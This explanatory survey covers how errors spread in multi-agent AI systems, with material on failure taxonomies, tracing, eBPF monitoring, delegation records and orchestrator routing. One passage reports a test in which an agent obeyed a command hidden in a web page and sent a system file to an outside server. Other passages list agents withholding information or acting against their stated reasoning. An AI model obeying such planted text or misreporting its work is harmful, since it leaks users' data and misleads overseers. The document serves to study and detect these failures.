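# Explaining and observing systems of cooperating AI agents, and tracing how errors spread between them

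## Recording a multi-agent run and explaining it

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents work on one task or on connected tasks. Businesses and researchers use these systems to write software, search the web, answer customers and process documents. An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and messages to pursue a task. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) breaks each turn of the loop into steps. The agent receives an observation, retrieves what it needs from memory, reasons, plans, picks an action, gets a result from a tool and stores the episode for the next turn.

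Developers divide work among agents because a single agent with many jobs tends to do them badly. Its instructions start to conflict, and the material for one job crowds out the material for another. But as Qi and colleagues point out, a small local error can spread through several rounds of messages between agents, and its origin is hard to find by the time anyone notices the damage.

In many systems an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task or an intermediate result to another. A handoff does not by itself grant delegated authority, which is the permission under which an agent acts for a person or another agent. For example, an agent that receives an invoice to read does not gain the right to spend money.

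### Common arrangements

In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "workflow" rather than "agents" when a programmer has fixed the order in advance, but adds that errors cascade through workflows too.

In an orchestrator-worker system, one agent divides the task and assigns the parts to workers. The workers usually see only their own part, so they are poorly placed to notice if the orchestrator divides the task badly or picks the wrong worker. Peers work without an orchestrator. They exchange messages, criticise one another and settle on an answer together, as in the "debates" that researchers stage between models. Independent workers all tackle the same question without seeing each other's answers, and a program merges the results by vote or average.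 Real systems mix these forms freely.

### The invoice example

One small system serves as the example throughout. A company tells an orchestrator, O, to pay its approved invoices. O sends one invoice to an extractor, E, whose job is to read the amount. A slower extractor, F, is also available. The invoice is for 1,200, but E reads 12,000. A checker, C, compares the reading with the document and misses the mistake. A payer, P, pays 12,000.

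E misreads 10% of invoices. C misses 20% of misreadings, and does so independently of E: the invoices that E finds hard are no harder for C. When C does catch a misreading it corrects the figure, and it never spoils a correct one, so every invoice ends in exactly one payment. P pays whatever C passes. The share of wrong payments is therefore

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%.

Of 1,000 invoices, E misreads 100, C corrects 80 of those, and P pays 20 wrong amounts.

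Reid and colleagues describe a very similar imaginary case, except that their company has no counterpart to C. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and a logistics agent books the trucks.

### Four different activities

Anyone who investigates the payment of 12,000 may be doing one of four things, which are easy to run together.

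A multi-agent run is usually recorded as a trace, an ordered set of linked entries called spans for model calls, tool calls and messages. Observability is how well someone can reconstruct what happened inside a system from what it records. A complete trace of the invoice run would show E's reading, C's approval and P's payment all finishing normally. The test suite *MAESTRO* (2026) found that when multi-agent runs go wrong, they often still finish without any hard error signal.

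Judging a run means comparing what happened with a standard, here the amount printed on the invoice. The result and the process need separate judgments, because a faulty process can still produce a right result, as it does for the 80 invoices in a thousand that C repairs. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used a language model to search 1,828 traces for local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome. The model found at least one in 140 of 258 successful runs (54.3%) and in 1,181 of 1,570 failed ones (75.2%). Two human auditors reviewed a sample and both upheld 64 of 73 such findings, but they also found errors the model had missed, so the true figures may be higher.

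Explaining a run means answering a why-question about it, and there are usually several such questions. For example, someone might ask why P paid 12,000 rather than 1,200, or why the invoice went to E rather than F. The answers draw on different parts of the record, and a good answer to one question may be useless for the other.

Assigning responsibility requires a view of what each party ought to have done, which no record of events contains. E made the mistake, C existed to catch it, O preferred speed, and somebody designed a payer that never questions an amount. Two investigators can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whom to hold responsible. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for naming the agent and step responsible for a failed run, and people who do it by hand disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats their disagreement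 as information about the case rather than as noise. Automated judges don't resolve this, since language models in the *MAESTRO* experiments disagreed about the cause of a failure even when they had identical inputs and definitions.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) code responsibility for a failure separately from the kind of failure and its place in the process. Their example is a tool call that keeps failing, for either of two reasons that look the same to the user. The agent is at fault if it ignores the error message and keeps retrying, but the fault lies outside the agent if it sent a valid request to an external service that had changed.

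### The argument for explaining the system

A system-level explanation accounts for an outcome by describing several agents' decisions and the links between them. Most research on explaining AI has dealt with one model at a time, so the claim that explaining models individually is not enough needs an argument.

The supplier received 12,000 because E misread the figure, C passed it, and P paid what C had passed. If any one of them had acted differently, the wrong payment would not have occurred.

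An explanation of one agent's output takes that agent's input as given. P paid 12,000 because it had received an approved invoice for 12,000. This explanation of P's behavior is complete, and it shows P working correctly.

The remaining premise is that the outcome also depends on facts that are not about any single agent. Suppose that C and E run on the same language model and have trouble with the same blurred scans. C still misses only 20% of the errors in a test set of ordinary misreadings, but it now misses half of the misreadings that E actually makes. E's error rate is still 10%, so wrong payments rise from 2% to 5%. Nobody could find this out by studying E and C separately. Reid and colleagues, who argue that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", call the general problem monoculture collapse.

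If the premises hold, explanations of O, E, C and P can each be correct while the payment remains unexplained. Combining the four explanations with the messages that connect them and the rule that P pays whatever C passes does explain the payment, but the result is a system-level explanation, because the messages and the rule are the links between the parts. The argument holds even if the group has no mysterious property of its own.

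A more serious objection is that a sufficiently reliable agent would make the question moot. If E never misread an invoice, C would have no errors to miss. If E misread one in a thousand, P would make one wrong payment in 5,000, and the company might reasonably stop caring why. Better agents would indeed leave fewer failures to explain in the invoice system.

It is weaker as a general claim, because some failures do not start with an agent's mistake. In another imaginary case from Reid and colleagues, an agent that runs a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents they can use power as normal, and the surge in demand knocks the substation out again. Each agent used the word correctly by the standards of its own field. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes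 the same point about automated control in general, where interactions among controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. Longer runs are also more likely to contain an error. If each step has a 1% chance of error, errors are independent and nothing is checked, a 50-step run has only about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no error.

Problems in practice can come from weak agents or from the way people have put them together, and how much each contributes is an empirical question.

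### The MAST taxonomy and its successors

Most later work starts from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), which introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Six expert annotators read 150 traces and developed categories from what they found instead of using a fixed list, a method social scientists call grounded theory. Over three rounds, annotators then labelled traces separately, compared results and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A value of 0.88 is high, but these annotators had worked out the definitions together.

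The result was 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating finished steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
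| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The shares come from a language model's labels for a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The model reached 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 against the experts' labels. One run can have several failures, so the shares are percentages of all labels, not of runs. An earlier version of the study gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and some papers still use those figures, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

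In the invoice run, C's slip is a clear case of incorrect checking. E's misreading fits none of the 14 modes well, because the taxonomy covers how agents work together, not every error a model can make. Li and colleagues ran into this limit when they judged that MAST could not express 39 of 50 failures drawn at random from public software projects. Their collection includes failures of single agents and outside services, which MAST was not designed to cover.

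Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove the failures they found, because an organisation of capable members can still fail if it is badly structured. But their traces came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old, so the shares in the table are not a reliable description of systems in late 2026.

Three of the MAST researchers joined a team at IBM to apply the taxonomy to newer models. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled 310 runs in which an agent diagnosed faults in computer infrastructure. The strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash, showed 2.6 distinct failure modes per failed run, compared with 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. This gives some support to the reliable-agent objection. The problems that remained in Gemini-3-Flash were mostly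 bad checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which covers the same three models, reports incorrect verification in 66% of its failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 94% and 50%, so incorrect verification is far from sufficient to make a run fail. Both analyses concern an agent working alone, so they can reveal little about handoffs.

Tests on actual teams also suggest that coordination is a source of failure. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the MAST procedure to teams of small models and found coordination failures in 67.8% of conversations before special training and 62.0% after it. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), an agent working on software tasks could receive advice from a stronger model. Verification failures stayed common, and a new kind of failure appeared in which the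 agent ignored the advice. This happened often when something other than the agent allocated the consultations.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of local mistakes with group failures. It compares 3,211 debates between models that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both. Coordination failures occurred in 53% of the failed debates and 14% of the successful ones, and a wrong framing persisted through the discussion in 60% and 8% respectively. Some of this gap is close to true by definition, since a group that never drops a wrong framing will seldom reach the right answer. That objection applies less to the equal rate of reasoning errors, which suggests that the failed and successful debates differed less in whether a model reasoned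 badly than in what the others did next. The debaters were open-weight models, several of them small.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* by Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) covers stronger models, drawing on more than 2,500 runs with agents built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and similar models. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and kept its own private files, so the setting is harder than a company's internal invoice system. The researchers sorted the failures into 20 modes. In none of the runs did they find an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes redid a calculation. Such checks happened only where the rules of the exchange forced them. The tagging was largely automatic and may have missed exceptions, and the study does not estimate how often each failure occurs. Still, even with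 models this capable, a false statement could pass from one agent to the next, much as E's 12,000 passed to P.

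## What an execution record shows and what it omits

Anyone investigating the payment of 12,000 will probably start with the trace. Engineers developed tracing for large websites, where one click can set off work on dozens of machines, and developers of multi-agent systems now use the same method.

### How a trace is built

Every trace has an identifier, which all its spans share. Each span also has its own identifier, a name, a start time, an end time and a status. Most spans carry the identifier of a parent as well, meaning the span that called them. In the invoice system, recording works like this:

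1. The company's instruction arrives. The software around O generates a trace identifier, T1, and opens a span with no parent.
2. O calls E. The software attaches T1 and the identifier of O's span to the call, a step that engineers call context propagation. Between web services, the identifiers travel in a header of the request, and a standard called W3C Trace Context sets the format.
3. The software around E reads the header and opens a new span. It copies T1 and enters O's span as the parent.
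4. E finishes. Its software closes the span and sends it to a central store. C and P do the same later, each separately.
5. The store collects all spans marked T1 and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

If the software around E ignores the header, E's span starts a new trace and nothing in the store connects it to O.

Here is the invoice run as a small trace. All eight spans belong to T1.

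| Span | Parent | Operation | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | O runs | "Pay the approved invoices" | OK |
| 2 | 1 | O calls its model | "Send this invoice to E" | OK |
| 3 | 1 | E runs | Amount: 12,000 | OK |
| 4 | 3 | E calls its model | "The total is 12,000" | OK |
| 5 | 1 | C runs | Approved: 12,000 | OK |
| 6 | 5 | C calls its model | "The figure matches" | OK |
| 7 | 1 | P runs | Pay 12,000 | OK |
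| 8 | 7 | P uses the bank's payment tool | 12,000 sent | OK |

The tree shows that O called E, C and P, and that the payment took place while P was running. The status column does not indicate a problem.

The tree also has no link from E to C, even though C's approval depended on E's reading. Parent links record calls, and O called both E and C. An investigator has to compare the contents of spans 3 and 5 to see that the figure travelled from E to C.

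### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides software for collecting traces and a common format for them. Its "semantic conventions" are agreed names for operations and fields. With them, one viewing tool can find, for example, the model name in spans from many products.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the fullest text on agents, defines one kind of span for creating an agent and another for invoking one. Span 3 above would be called "invoke_agent E". Every such span must name the operation and the model provider. The software should add the agent's name, identifier and version if it has them. It records instructions and messages only if someone turns on that setting. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the tree of spans for a coding assistant, with an "invoke_agent" span at the top and,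 below it, a "chat" span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool use.

These conventions are still a draft. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository, where they can change independently of its other conventions. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for a company that sells tracing tools, that on 21 August the repository still had the status "Development" and no official release. At the start of December, the page *Moved* on OpenTelemetry's site still sent readers to the new repository.

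An unfinished standard causes trouble because different versions are in use at once. OpenTelemetry told developers whose software followed version 1.36 or earlier to keep that version as the default. OpenTelemetry has since renamed the field "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the new name will miss spans from older software.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for agents, workflows, conversations, retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls, but none for the permission under which an agent acts.

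### Recording agents from the operating system

The spans described so far come from code inside the agent's software, and that code can only record what passes through it. If an agent runs a shell command that starts a script, and the script deletes three files, the trace may contain only one successful tool call.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead records agents from the outside. On a Linux machine, a program has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network, whichever agent framework its developers chose. AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system).

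AgentSight collects two streams of events. The first contains the agent's exchanges with its model. These are encrypted when they cross the network, so AgentSight reads them inside the encryption library, where the text is unencrypted. The second contains system events such as program starts, file openings and network connections. To exclude unrelated activity, AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants.

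It then matches the two streams using three clues. A system event probably belongs to a model's reply if it comes from the agent's family of processes, follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and contains a filename, web address or command from the reply. Zheng and colleagues write that these clues "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong, because if P paid two invoices for the same amount to the same supplier at the same moment, the clues would fit both payments equally well.

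Finally, a second language model reads the matched events and looks for anything suspicious. In one test, an agent had to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent obeyed the command and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another case, six agents wrote software together and produced 3,153 events after matching. The record showed that some agents kept waiting for files that others had locked. Each case is a single demonstration, so neither shows how often the system detects problems or raises false alarms.

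The measured overhead is small. The researchers timed the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each with and without AgentSight.

| Task | Without (s) | With (s) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 | 132.33 | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 | 23.64 | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 | 92.72 | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. An agent's running time varies from run to run, so three runs are too few to reliably measure differences of about a second. The timings also don't include the price of running the second model.

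This way of recording is becoming common for software in general. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool, which traces Linux programs without changes to their source code. But the method requires access to the machine, so a company whose agents run on a provider's servers depends on what the provider chooses to export. In *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, Smith (2026) reports that Anthropic added an export of agent traces to its Claude Platform in October, in public beta.

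### Why logs and traces cannot show whose authority an agent used

Suppose a finance manager and a warehouse manager have both asked O to pay invoices. O serves them at the same time and uses the same payer and bank account for both. Afterwards, the bank's log contains a payment of 12,000 by P. The company wants to know which manager's permission covered it.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs and traces are not, in general, enough to answer this kind of question. The paper uses "delegation" to mean a grant of authority that can outlive any single run.

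Let V be the set of recorded events and K the causal links between them, such as the parent links in a trace. Let a be the attributes of each event, including who acted, on what and when. Let D be the set of delegations. The company is looking for the relation R ⊆ D × V, which pairs each event with the delegation that covered it.

The proposition states that when the attributes of a record (V, K, a) do not encode the delegation, two different relations, R and R′, produce exactly the same record. No one can therefore tell from the record alone which relation is true.

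The proof is short. Recording amounts to a function that takes in everything, including R, and puts out only (V, K, a):

f(V, K, a, D, R) = (V, K, a).

Suppose there are at least two events and two delegations, d₁ and d₂. Let S and S′ be different sets, each containing some but not all of the events. R assigns the events in S to d₁ and the rest to d₂, and R′ does the same with S′. R and R′ differ, but f does not depend on either, so its output is the same.

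Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with six events from one agent that works with a file store (Drive), a chat service (Slack) and a wiki (Confluence). The events belong to two traces, A and B. The table's last two columns show two ways to divide the events between the delegations.

| Event | Recorded action | Trace | Division by trace | Division by action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read a file in Drive | A | d₁ | d₁ |
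| e₂ | Read messages in Slack | B | d₂ | d₁ |
| e₃ | Read a file in Drive | A | d₁ | d₁ |
| e₄ | Read a page in Confluence | B | d₂ | d₁ |
| e₅ | Post a message in Slack | B | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₆ | Write a file in Drive | A | d₁ | d₂ |

If we divide the record by trace, one person asked for work on files and another asked for a summary in the chat. If we divide it by action, one person asked the agent to gather information and another asked it to write things up. The two divisions assign e₂, e₄ and e₆ differently, and the record is consistent with both. If the file written in e₆ leaked a secret, we could not tell from the record whose permission covered the writing.

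The division by action replaces one in the original that Mishra and Sharad contrast with the division by trace, although the two are identical. Their division gives d₁ everything done in Drive, but the Drive events are e₁, e₃ and e₆, the same events as in trace A. This mistake does not affect the general proof. Six events can be divided between two delegations in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each delegation covers at least one event.

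The result matters because investigators tend to treat one trace as one piece of authorised work, and nothing in the trace justifies this. Mathematically, the result is close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that an unrecorded fact cannot be read off the record.

The proof also assumes that every division is possible, but an investigator can often rule some out. If the warehouse manager's permission had expired the day before, only the finance manager's permission could have covered the payment. Such outside knowledge can narrow 62 divisions to one. Some individual cases therefore remain easy, even though the proposition rules out a general method.

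### Session identifiers and the separation of authority from execution

Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why stamping every event with a session or task number does not solve this problem. Agents that run on different platforms each open their own session, so one delegation can be scattered over several. Retries open more sessions. A session number is also a flat label, so it cannot show that one agent passed part of its authority to another.

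More fundamentally, authority and execution are structured differently. Suppose the finance manager gives O permission to handle invoices, and O passes on permission to read documents to E and permission to make payments to P. The authority graph has three delegations, with arrows from the manager's permission to the two narrower ones. The execution graph is the tree of eight spans, and that single trace contains work done under all three delegations. If the bank is offline and P tries again the next morning, the second attempt may well start a new trace, although it falls under the same permission as the first. Neither graph can be derived from the other, so the record has to hold both, along with the relation R that connects them.

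From this Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements. They judge existing records against them as follows.

| Requirement | Audit logs | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Each event carries a lasting identifier for its delegation | No | Partly: a trace can carry one but does not define it |
| The record keeps authority separate from causal order | No | No |
| The record links each delegation to those that came from it | No | No |
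| All tools use the same terms for actions and resources | Partly | Partly |

The third requirement lets people look up everything that happened under the manager's permission, including what E and P did. The fourth matters because tools may use different names for writing, such as "commit" in one and "edit" in another.

Their remedy is a gateway, software that agents must go through to reach their tools. The gateway issues an identifier for each delegation and ties it to a person who has logged in. It attaches the identifier to every call and translates the action into a common term such as "read", "write", "share" or "invoke". When it finds no delegation, it marks the event as unbound, so that nobody has to guess what a blank means. Adding a delegation identifier to an ordinary trace would not be enough, because an agent could then write in any identifier.

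In a small test deployment, the gateway increased the average event size from 341 to 588 bytes. It added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead in full-scale use.

They also simulated three kinds of work to see how often the events under one delegation of authority fail to form a single connected trace. When an agent read from several tools in parallel, the median delegation was spread over 35 groups of events with no causal link between them. With many retries, the median was 55 groups. But when several agents worked together, each delegation matched a single connected trace. The researchers attribute this to how they set up the simulation, but their experiment still does not demonstrate the problem in the case closest to the invoice system. They also used the simulation to compare older methods of grouping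 events, but the paper's text and its results table pair the methods and scores differently.

A gateway's record omits several things, most importantly intent. The record could establish that P paid 12,000 under the finance manager's permission to pay approved invoices, but not that the manager wanted P to pay 1,200. Similarly, if an agent follows an instruction hidden in a document, the gateway attributes the action to the user whose permission the agent was using. The record does not show whether the user wanted the action, the agent made a mistake, or an attacker planned it.

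Agents may also reach a tool without going through the gateway. An investigator can then at best notice that a tool on the company's list produced no events when it should have. Someone malicious could split an operation into many narrow delegations that each look harmless, although the gateway would still link them all to the same person.

### Provenance: where a piece of information came from

Parent links do not capture authority, and they also left out the path the figure took from E to C. Provenance records are meant to capture such paths.

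The best-known standard, W3C PROV (2013), describes the history of data in terms of entities (such as documents or figures), activities that use or produce them, and agents that take part. In the invoice run, E's reading is an activity that used one entity, the scan, and produced another, the figure 12,000. C's check and P's payment both used that figure. A PROV record would contain the link between E and C that the tree of calls lacks.

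As Mishra and Sharad point out, PROV can represent delegations too, and one could express their own model in it. But PROV does not specify who may issue a delegation's identifier or what a missing identifier means. It also depends on someone recording the links. When a language model receives ten documents and writes one sentence, software can easily record that the model had all ten, but it is much harder to establish which of them the sentence came from.

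### Checking a trace against rules

A complete record of a large system may be too long for anyone to read. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose checking traces automatically against "contracts", which are rules that a program can evaluate as true or false. A contract can apply to a single step, the run so far, or the whole run.

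An extended execution trace records, for each step, the agent and its role, the action and its result, links to the supporting evidence, the contracts that applied, and the verdict on each contract. When a run breaks a rule, a program can identify the first step that broke it.

One of their templates is "verify before acting". Any action with outside effects must follow a verification step within the last h steps. If the action takes place at step t, there has to be a verification at some step t′ with

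t − h ≤ t′ < t.

Another template restricts each agent to the services on its list. A third requires some measure of the remaining work, such as the number of unfinished subtasks, to fall at least once within a set number of steps unless the run ends.

The invoice run can be reduced to four steps, in which O assigns the task, E reads, C approves and P pays. With h = 2, the payment at step 4 satisfies the contract "verify before acting", because C checked the figure at step 3. The contract would catch a run in which O skipped C to save time, but not one in which C checked badly. All 1,000 invoices in the example pass, including the 20 with wrong payments.

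A different rule would have worked. If every payment above 5,000 needed a person's approval, the contract would fail at step 4. If every reading had to match the amount on the purchase order, it would fail at step 2. The run's first violation is therefore at P or at E, depending on which rules somebody wrote beforehand. A violation shows where the run broke a rule, which may not be where the error began.

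The framework can also enforce contracts during a run, using a component that can allow an action, block it or rewrite it. For instance, it can turn a payment into a request for approval. Paduraru and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how many real failures the contracts would catch or how often they would stop harmless work.

### Cost, privacy and gaps

For each agent framework, someone has to write the code that produces the spans. This means finding places where the code can attach, matching the framework's operations to the standard names, testing the result and updating it whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work. The project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the agents' plan and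 the finished code.

Execution records take up a lot of storage mainly when they include messages. Each call usually sends the model the whole conversation again, and the input messages field records all of it. If each of n turns adds m tokens, a complete record contains m + 2m + … + nm = m·n(n + 1)/2 tokens of input. For 50 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the record holds 1,275,000 input tokens for a conversation of 50,000. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow software to shorten the messages, but this may remove text that an investigator later needs.

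Companies can also save money by keeping only a sample of traces. But failures are rare, so a random sample may contain few or none of them. If the company keeps 10% of its invoice traces, it can expect to keep 2 of the 20 traces with wrong payments, and has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of keeping none. Keeping every trace with an error status would not help, because the run that paid 12,000 had no error status.

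Records leave out content mainly to protect privacy. Prompts and tool arguments can contain personal data or business secrets, and software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions does not capture them by default. Under this default, the invoice trace would lose its content column. An investigator would see that E called a model, how long the call took and how many tokens it used, but not the figures 1,200 or 12,000. Diagnosis is also less accurate without the agents' inputs. AgentSight records the content by reading the decrypted messages directly, but this makes its records more sensitive.

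As a compromise, Paduraru and colleagues suggest storing identifiers, redacted values and hashes (short codes computed from a piece of data). Matching hashes would show that E, C and P all handled the same figure, without the record having to contain it.

Entries can also be missing by accident. If the trace has no span for C, O may never have called C, which would point to a bad decision by O. It is also possible that C did its work but a recording fault lost the span, or that another company holds that part of the record.

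Even a complete trace shows little about how a model arrived at its answer. Many models produce a chain of reasoning before they reply, and providers often keep it hidden. OpenTelemetry's field list has a field for the number of reasoning tokens but no separate one for the reasoning text. Wang writes that better conventions cannot expose "hidden model reasoning". AgentSight cannot recover this reasoning either if it never leaves the provider's servers.

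Access to the agents' reasoning would not fully explain a run, because what a model writes may not match what it does. Cemri and colleagues list this mismatch among the 14 failure modes in their taxonomy. The trace of the invoice run also has no entry for F, the slower extractor, because O never called it. Span 2 records that O chose E, but unless O's model wrote down the alternatives, nothing shows that O considered F.

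## Why a task went to one agent and not another

O assigned the invoice to E rather than F, and E misread it. Whether anyone can find out why O chose E depends on how O assigns tasks.

### How orchestrators choose

In a fixed workflow, a programmer wrote the rule for choosing an agent before the invoice arrived. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) gives the examples of sending mathematics questions to agent A, or sending questions above a set difficulty to a stronger agent. If the company's code sends every scanned invoice to E, then that rule and the invoice being a scan fully explain why E got it, though only the programmer can explain why the rule exists.

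Some systems fix the workflow only after a model has planned it. In *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model draws a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, which an ordinary scheduler then carries out. The scheduler is easy to explain, but that doesn't explain why the model drew the graph as it did. Zhu and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-orchestration", where the supposed orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself, which may leave hardly any handoffs to explain.

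An orchestrator can also follow a scoring rule, which computes a number for each agent and picks the highest. A learned router computes numbers too, but its formula comes from training. Tsang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration*, train a scoring model on pairs of examples from multi-agent runs, one better and one worse. They use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that option a beats option b is

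e^(rₐ) / (e^(rₐ) + e^(r_b)),

where rₐ and r_b are the two scores. If giving the invoice to E scored one point more than giving it to F, the model would expect E to be the better choice 73% of the time. An investigator could log both scores and still not know what about the invoice or the agents produced them, because no part of the network corresponds to a readable rule such as "prefer the faster agent".

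Finally, O may be a language model that reads descriptions of E and F and names one. The record then contains the name and perhaps a sentence justifying the choice.

Chance can also affect which agent gets a task. Some routers usually pick the best agent but, with a small probability, try another to learn about it. If F receives an invoice this way, the random draw is the explanation, and someone investigating can find it only if the draw was recorded.

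### A choice that anyone can recalculate

ORCH answers exam questions with three agents, each running on a different company's model. An optional router keeps four running figures for each agent: correctness, response time, cost and stability (how often it times out or returns something unusable). After each question, the router updates every figure s by the formula

EMAₛ(t) = α · s(t) + (1 − α) · EMAₛ(t − 1).

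EMA stands for exponential moving average, s(t) is the latest observation, and α is the weight given to it, between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the latest observation has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and so on.

Correctness raises an agent's score, while delay, cost and instability lower it. Zhou and Chan do not give the weights, so the ones here are invented, as are the figures for E and F:

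score = quality − 0.01 × seconds − 0.02 × cents − instability.

| Agent | Quality | Seconds | Cents | Instability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| F | 0.98 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.84 |

O picks E, and there are three kinds of explanation for this.

A *stated reason* is the ground that the orchestrator itself gives, such as "E is faster".

A *contrastive explanation* gives the differences between the chosen agent and a rejected one that account for the choice. Compared with E, F scores 0.08 higher for quality, 0.08 lower for time and 0.02 lower for cost. The stated reason is therefore incomplete, because E's speed only offsets F's accuracy. E scores higher overall because F also costs a cent more.

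A *reversal* is a change in the inputs that would have led to the other choice. O would have picked F if F had answered in less than 8 seconds, or if E's quality had been below 0.88. A choice usually has many reversals, and the useful ones are small changes that someone could make.

If someone then tells the router that 12,000 was wrong, the same arithmetic lowers E's quality to 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. E's score drops to 0.77, so the next invoice goes to F. But C approved the figure, and if the router treats that approval as proof of a correct reading, E's quality rises to 0.91 despite the error. Zhou and Chan acknowledge that their router needs the right answers, which a benchmark supplies. A live system would need a substitute, such as a checker's verdict or later feedback from users.

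ORCH's router is easier to defend for its readability than for its results. By default, it sends every question to all three agents and decides only which agent splits up the question and which merges the answers. On 300 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, accuracy was 82.0% with the router and 81.3% without it. The system got 15 questions right only with the router and 13 only without it, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

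### DecisionBench: choosing from descriptions

When the orchestrator is a language model, its choice of agent can't be recalculated from a formula. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such models choose. It tested 11 models from seven companies on tasks from three existing benchmarks: GAIA (questions that need tools and research), τ-bench (customer service) and BFCL (calling software functions over several turns). Each model could do the work itself or hand a subtask to any of the other ten. The receiving model was given only the text of the subtask.

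The researchers ran every model under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 task runs. The conditions differed in what the orchestrator could learn about its peers. To score a handoff, a program inferred which skill the orchestrator had mainly been using. The best-suited peer was the one with the highest pass rate for that skill on a separate set of tasks.

| Information about the peers | Handoffs scored | Went to the best-suited peer |
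|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Descriptions from public sources, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Measured pass rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Descriptions by two judge models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured pass rates, only on request | 122 | 29.5% |

Choosing at random among ten peers would find the best one about 10% of the time. The orchestrators did best when they had to look up a peer's record with a tool. Gao and colleagues suggest that a list in the prompt encourages models to match on names instead of reading the details, and they recommend supplying such information through tools.

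The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than the jump from 14.2% to 29.5% suggests. The prompt with names only also lacked a paragraph on when to delegate, so that comparison changes two things. The two conditions with measured pass rates, at 20.8% and 29.5%, differ only in how they supply this information. With so few handoffs, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100 if the way of supplying the information made no difference. The measure of suitability is also rough. In the four conditions with information, 688 of the 832 scored handoffs fell under one skill, the program's default label for tool calls that fit no other category.

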